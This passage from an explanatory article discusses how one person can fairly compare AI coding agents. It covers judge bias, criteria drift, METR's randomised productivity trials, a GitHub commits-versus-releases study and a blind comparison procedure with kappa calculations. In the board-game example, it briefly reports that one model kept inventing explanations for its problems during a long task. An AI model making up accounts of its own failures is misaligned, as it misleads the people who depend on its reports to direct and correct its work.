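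A set of past requests also leaves out anything the user never asked for. Someone who stopped giving an agent database work a year ago has no database tasks to test, even if newer agents do that work well.

How good an answer seems can depend on which agent the user thinks produced it. In *Agentic test processes*, Max Bittker, who runs a startup that builds training environments for AI, gives the example of a user who is amazed by a new model, then realises they were still using the old one the whole time. A high price, a launch announcement or an annual subscription could have a similar effect.

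In *LLM Benchmarks* (2026), AkitaOnRails added a blind check, in which an independent judge scored projects without knowing which model had written them. The judge found faults in GPT-5.5's project that AkitaOnRails had missed, including a version of the application set up for development instead of real use. After confirming the faults by hand, AkitaOnRails lowered the score from 96 to 85, which moved the model to twelfth place. A second reading might have found these faults even if the judge had known the model's name, so the correction doesn't prove that the name had influenced the first score.

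A reviewer's standards can also shift during grading. Husain and Shankar call this "criteria drift" and consider it a normal part of learning what matters. For example, a reviewer may realise only after reading several conversations that a refund process follows the policy but frustrates customers. Husain and Shankar advise against writing a detailed rubric before reading any examples, because reviewers who focus on a checklist can overlook problems that aren't on it.

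Drift becomes unfair when it affects one agent more than another. Suppose the support manager grades all of Agent A's refunds on Monday and all of Agent B's on Tuesday. On Monday evening she decides that every message should say when the money will arrive. Agent B then loses marks for an omission she ignored in Agent A's work.

A tester's skill with a familiar tool can also decide the result. A programmer who has used one agent for a year knows how much detail to give it and when to interrupt it, but may try a rival for only half an hour. The programmer may also blame a model for a fault in the software around it. In AkitaOnRails' July test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62 in OpenCode and 88 in Google's harness, which avoided a bug in the connection to the model.

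The user's guidance matters most in long jobs. *Agentic test processes* describes a short test, writing a program to play a board game, in which Claude Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5.5. When the author directed agents through the much longer job of building a very strong player, GPT seemed better, because Opus kept inventing explanations for its problems. The author isn't sure why the results differed. Someone who guided the agents differently might have preferred Opus.

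Finally, one person may never see a rare failure. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file once in every 2,000 jobs. A programmer who gives it ten jobs a day for 20 working days has about a 10% chance of seeing this happen:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2000}\right)^{200}\approx 0.095.$$

Nine out of ten such programmers would finish the month believing that the agent never deletes the wrong file, but a company with 100 of them would see it delete the wrong file about ten times.

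### Does the agent save any time?

Comparing two agents doesn't show whether either is better than working without one. A randomised trial by the AI evaluator METR found that people can be badly wrong when they judge this from experience.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to one condition. When a task allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the effect as

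$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}}-1,$$

adjusted for the expected difficulty of the tasks. A negative result means that AI saved time.

| Who estimated the effect | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, before seeing the results | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, before seeing the results | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
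| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers thought afterwards that AI had cut the time to 48 minutes, but the measured effect would have increased it to 71 minutes.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. But a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it.

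Becker and colleagues found evidence that five factors contributed to the slowdown. The developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. Its work was also often unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Unfamiliarity with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the result. The 44% of developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

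The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and the developers reported their own working times. The result covers only experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well. A beginner, or someone starting a new project, might have saved time with the same tools.

### What the follow-up changed

In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

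METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The trial also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

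The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to what current agents do, but the follow-up can't provide a reliable figure to replace it. It also gives no reason to trust people's estimates more. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's staff reported the smallest increase in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew that people's estimates had earlier differed from the measured results.

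### More code doesn't mean as many more releases

A programmer could avoid relying on impressions by counting finished work, but the result depends on what they count. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who had adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work independently was to raise commits by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

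The 180% and 30% figures don't cover quite the same tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate how independent agents affect releases, because these agents can't release software directly. Without those agents, the increase in commits was 140%, still far above 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Suppose a new feature at the kettle shop takes four hours to write and six to review, test and release. If an agent halves the writing time, the feature takes eight hours instead of ten, so the shop can release only 25% more features in the same time.

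Even released software may not help anyone. The researchers also examined four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps rose, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The apps may have been poor, or people may not have discovered them yet.

The study wasn't randomised, so some developers may have adopted AI just as they were becoming busier. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching developers on past activity and by checking that tools without AI didn't produce the same pattern. They also had no data on most of the software that companies write for internal use, and they measured quality only indirectly. The results are a reason for someone testing alone to count both commits and the features that customers use.

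### A procedure for one person

One person can reduce several of these problems with little extra work. Suppose the kettle shop's support manager wants to compare two agents on 40 refund requests.

1. She reads about 30 old transcripts and writes down what a good result requires. She doesn't use these requests in the comparison.
2. She picks the 40 requests by a rule, such as every tenth request from last month, so that she doesn't choose the ones she happens to remember.
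3. A colleague runs both agents on each request, removes their names and any obvious clues, and puts the two results side by side in random order.
4. She checks whether each result meets the essential requirements, such as the correct refund. Then she chooses the better of the two and guesses which agent produced it.
5. If she thinks of a new criterion, she writes it down and applies it to all 40 pairs, including those she has already judged.
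6. A week later, she judges 20 of the pairs again with the sides swapped, without looking at her earlier choices.
7. A second person judges the same 20 pairs independently.

The essential requirements matter because the better of two results may still be unacceptable. The guesses show whether hiding the names worked. If she correctly identifies the agents in 30 of the 40 pairs, she can probably recognise them by their style, so her choices aren't blind.

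Here is how her two rounds of choices might compare:

| | Second round: A better | Second round: B better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round: A better | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| First round: B better | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 20 |

She made the same choice for 15 of the 20 pairs, or 75%. Chance alone would give 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35, or 53%, so Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{0.75-0.53}{1-0.53}\approx 0.47.$$

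She is fairly consistent, but five of her 20 choices changed within a week. She could treat those pairs as ties. Because the sides were swapped, she picked the same side both times in each of those pairs. If it was always the left side, position may have influenced her. With only 20 pairs, kappa is a rough estimate, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

Now suppose the second person agrees with the manager's first-round choices on only 12 of the 20 pairs and prefers each agent ten times. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.20. The two may be applying different standards: perhaps the manager prefers short messages and her colleague wants every message to give the refund date. She could not have discovered this by repeating her own judgements, because a person can make the same mistake consistently. They can discuss the pairs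 they disagree on and add a rule about dates, and the manager can still make the final decision.

Forty requests from last month won't reveal most rare failures or include any new kind of request. If the manager wrote the instructions for both agents, they may suit the one she knows better. A blind comparison also can't show whether her team would work faster without either agent.

To test that, she could copy METR's design on a small scale. Before each job, she would write down what it involves and how long she expects it to take, then toss a coin to decide whether to use an agent. She would record the time until the work was fully checked, including any corrections. If her jobs varied as much as those in the first METR trial, 40 of them would give a wide margin of error. If she found no difference, the true effect of the agent could still be anywhere from about 32% less time per job to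 47% more. She would probably notice if it halved her time, but not if it saved 10%. She would also have to do about half the jobs without an agent, which many of METR's developers were no longer willing to do.
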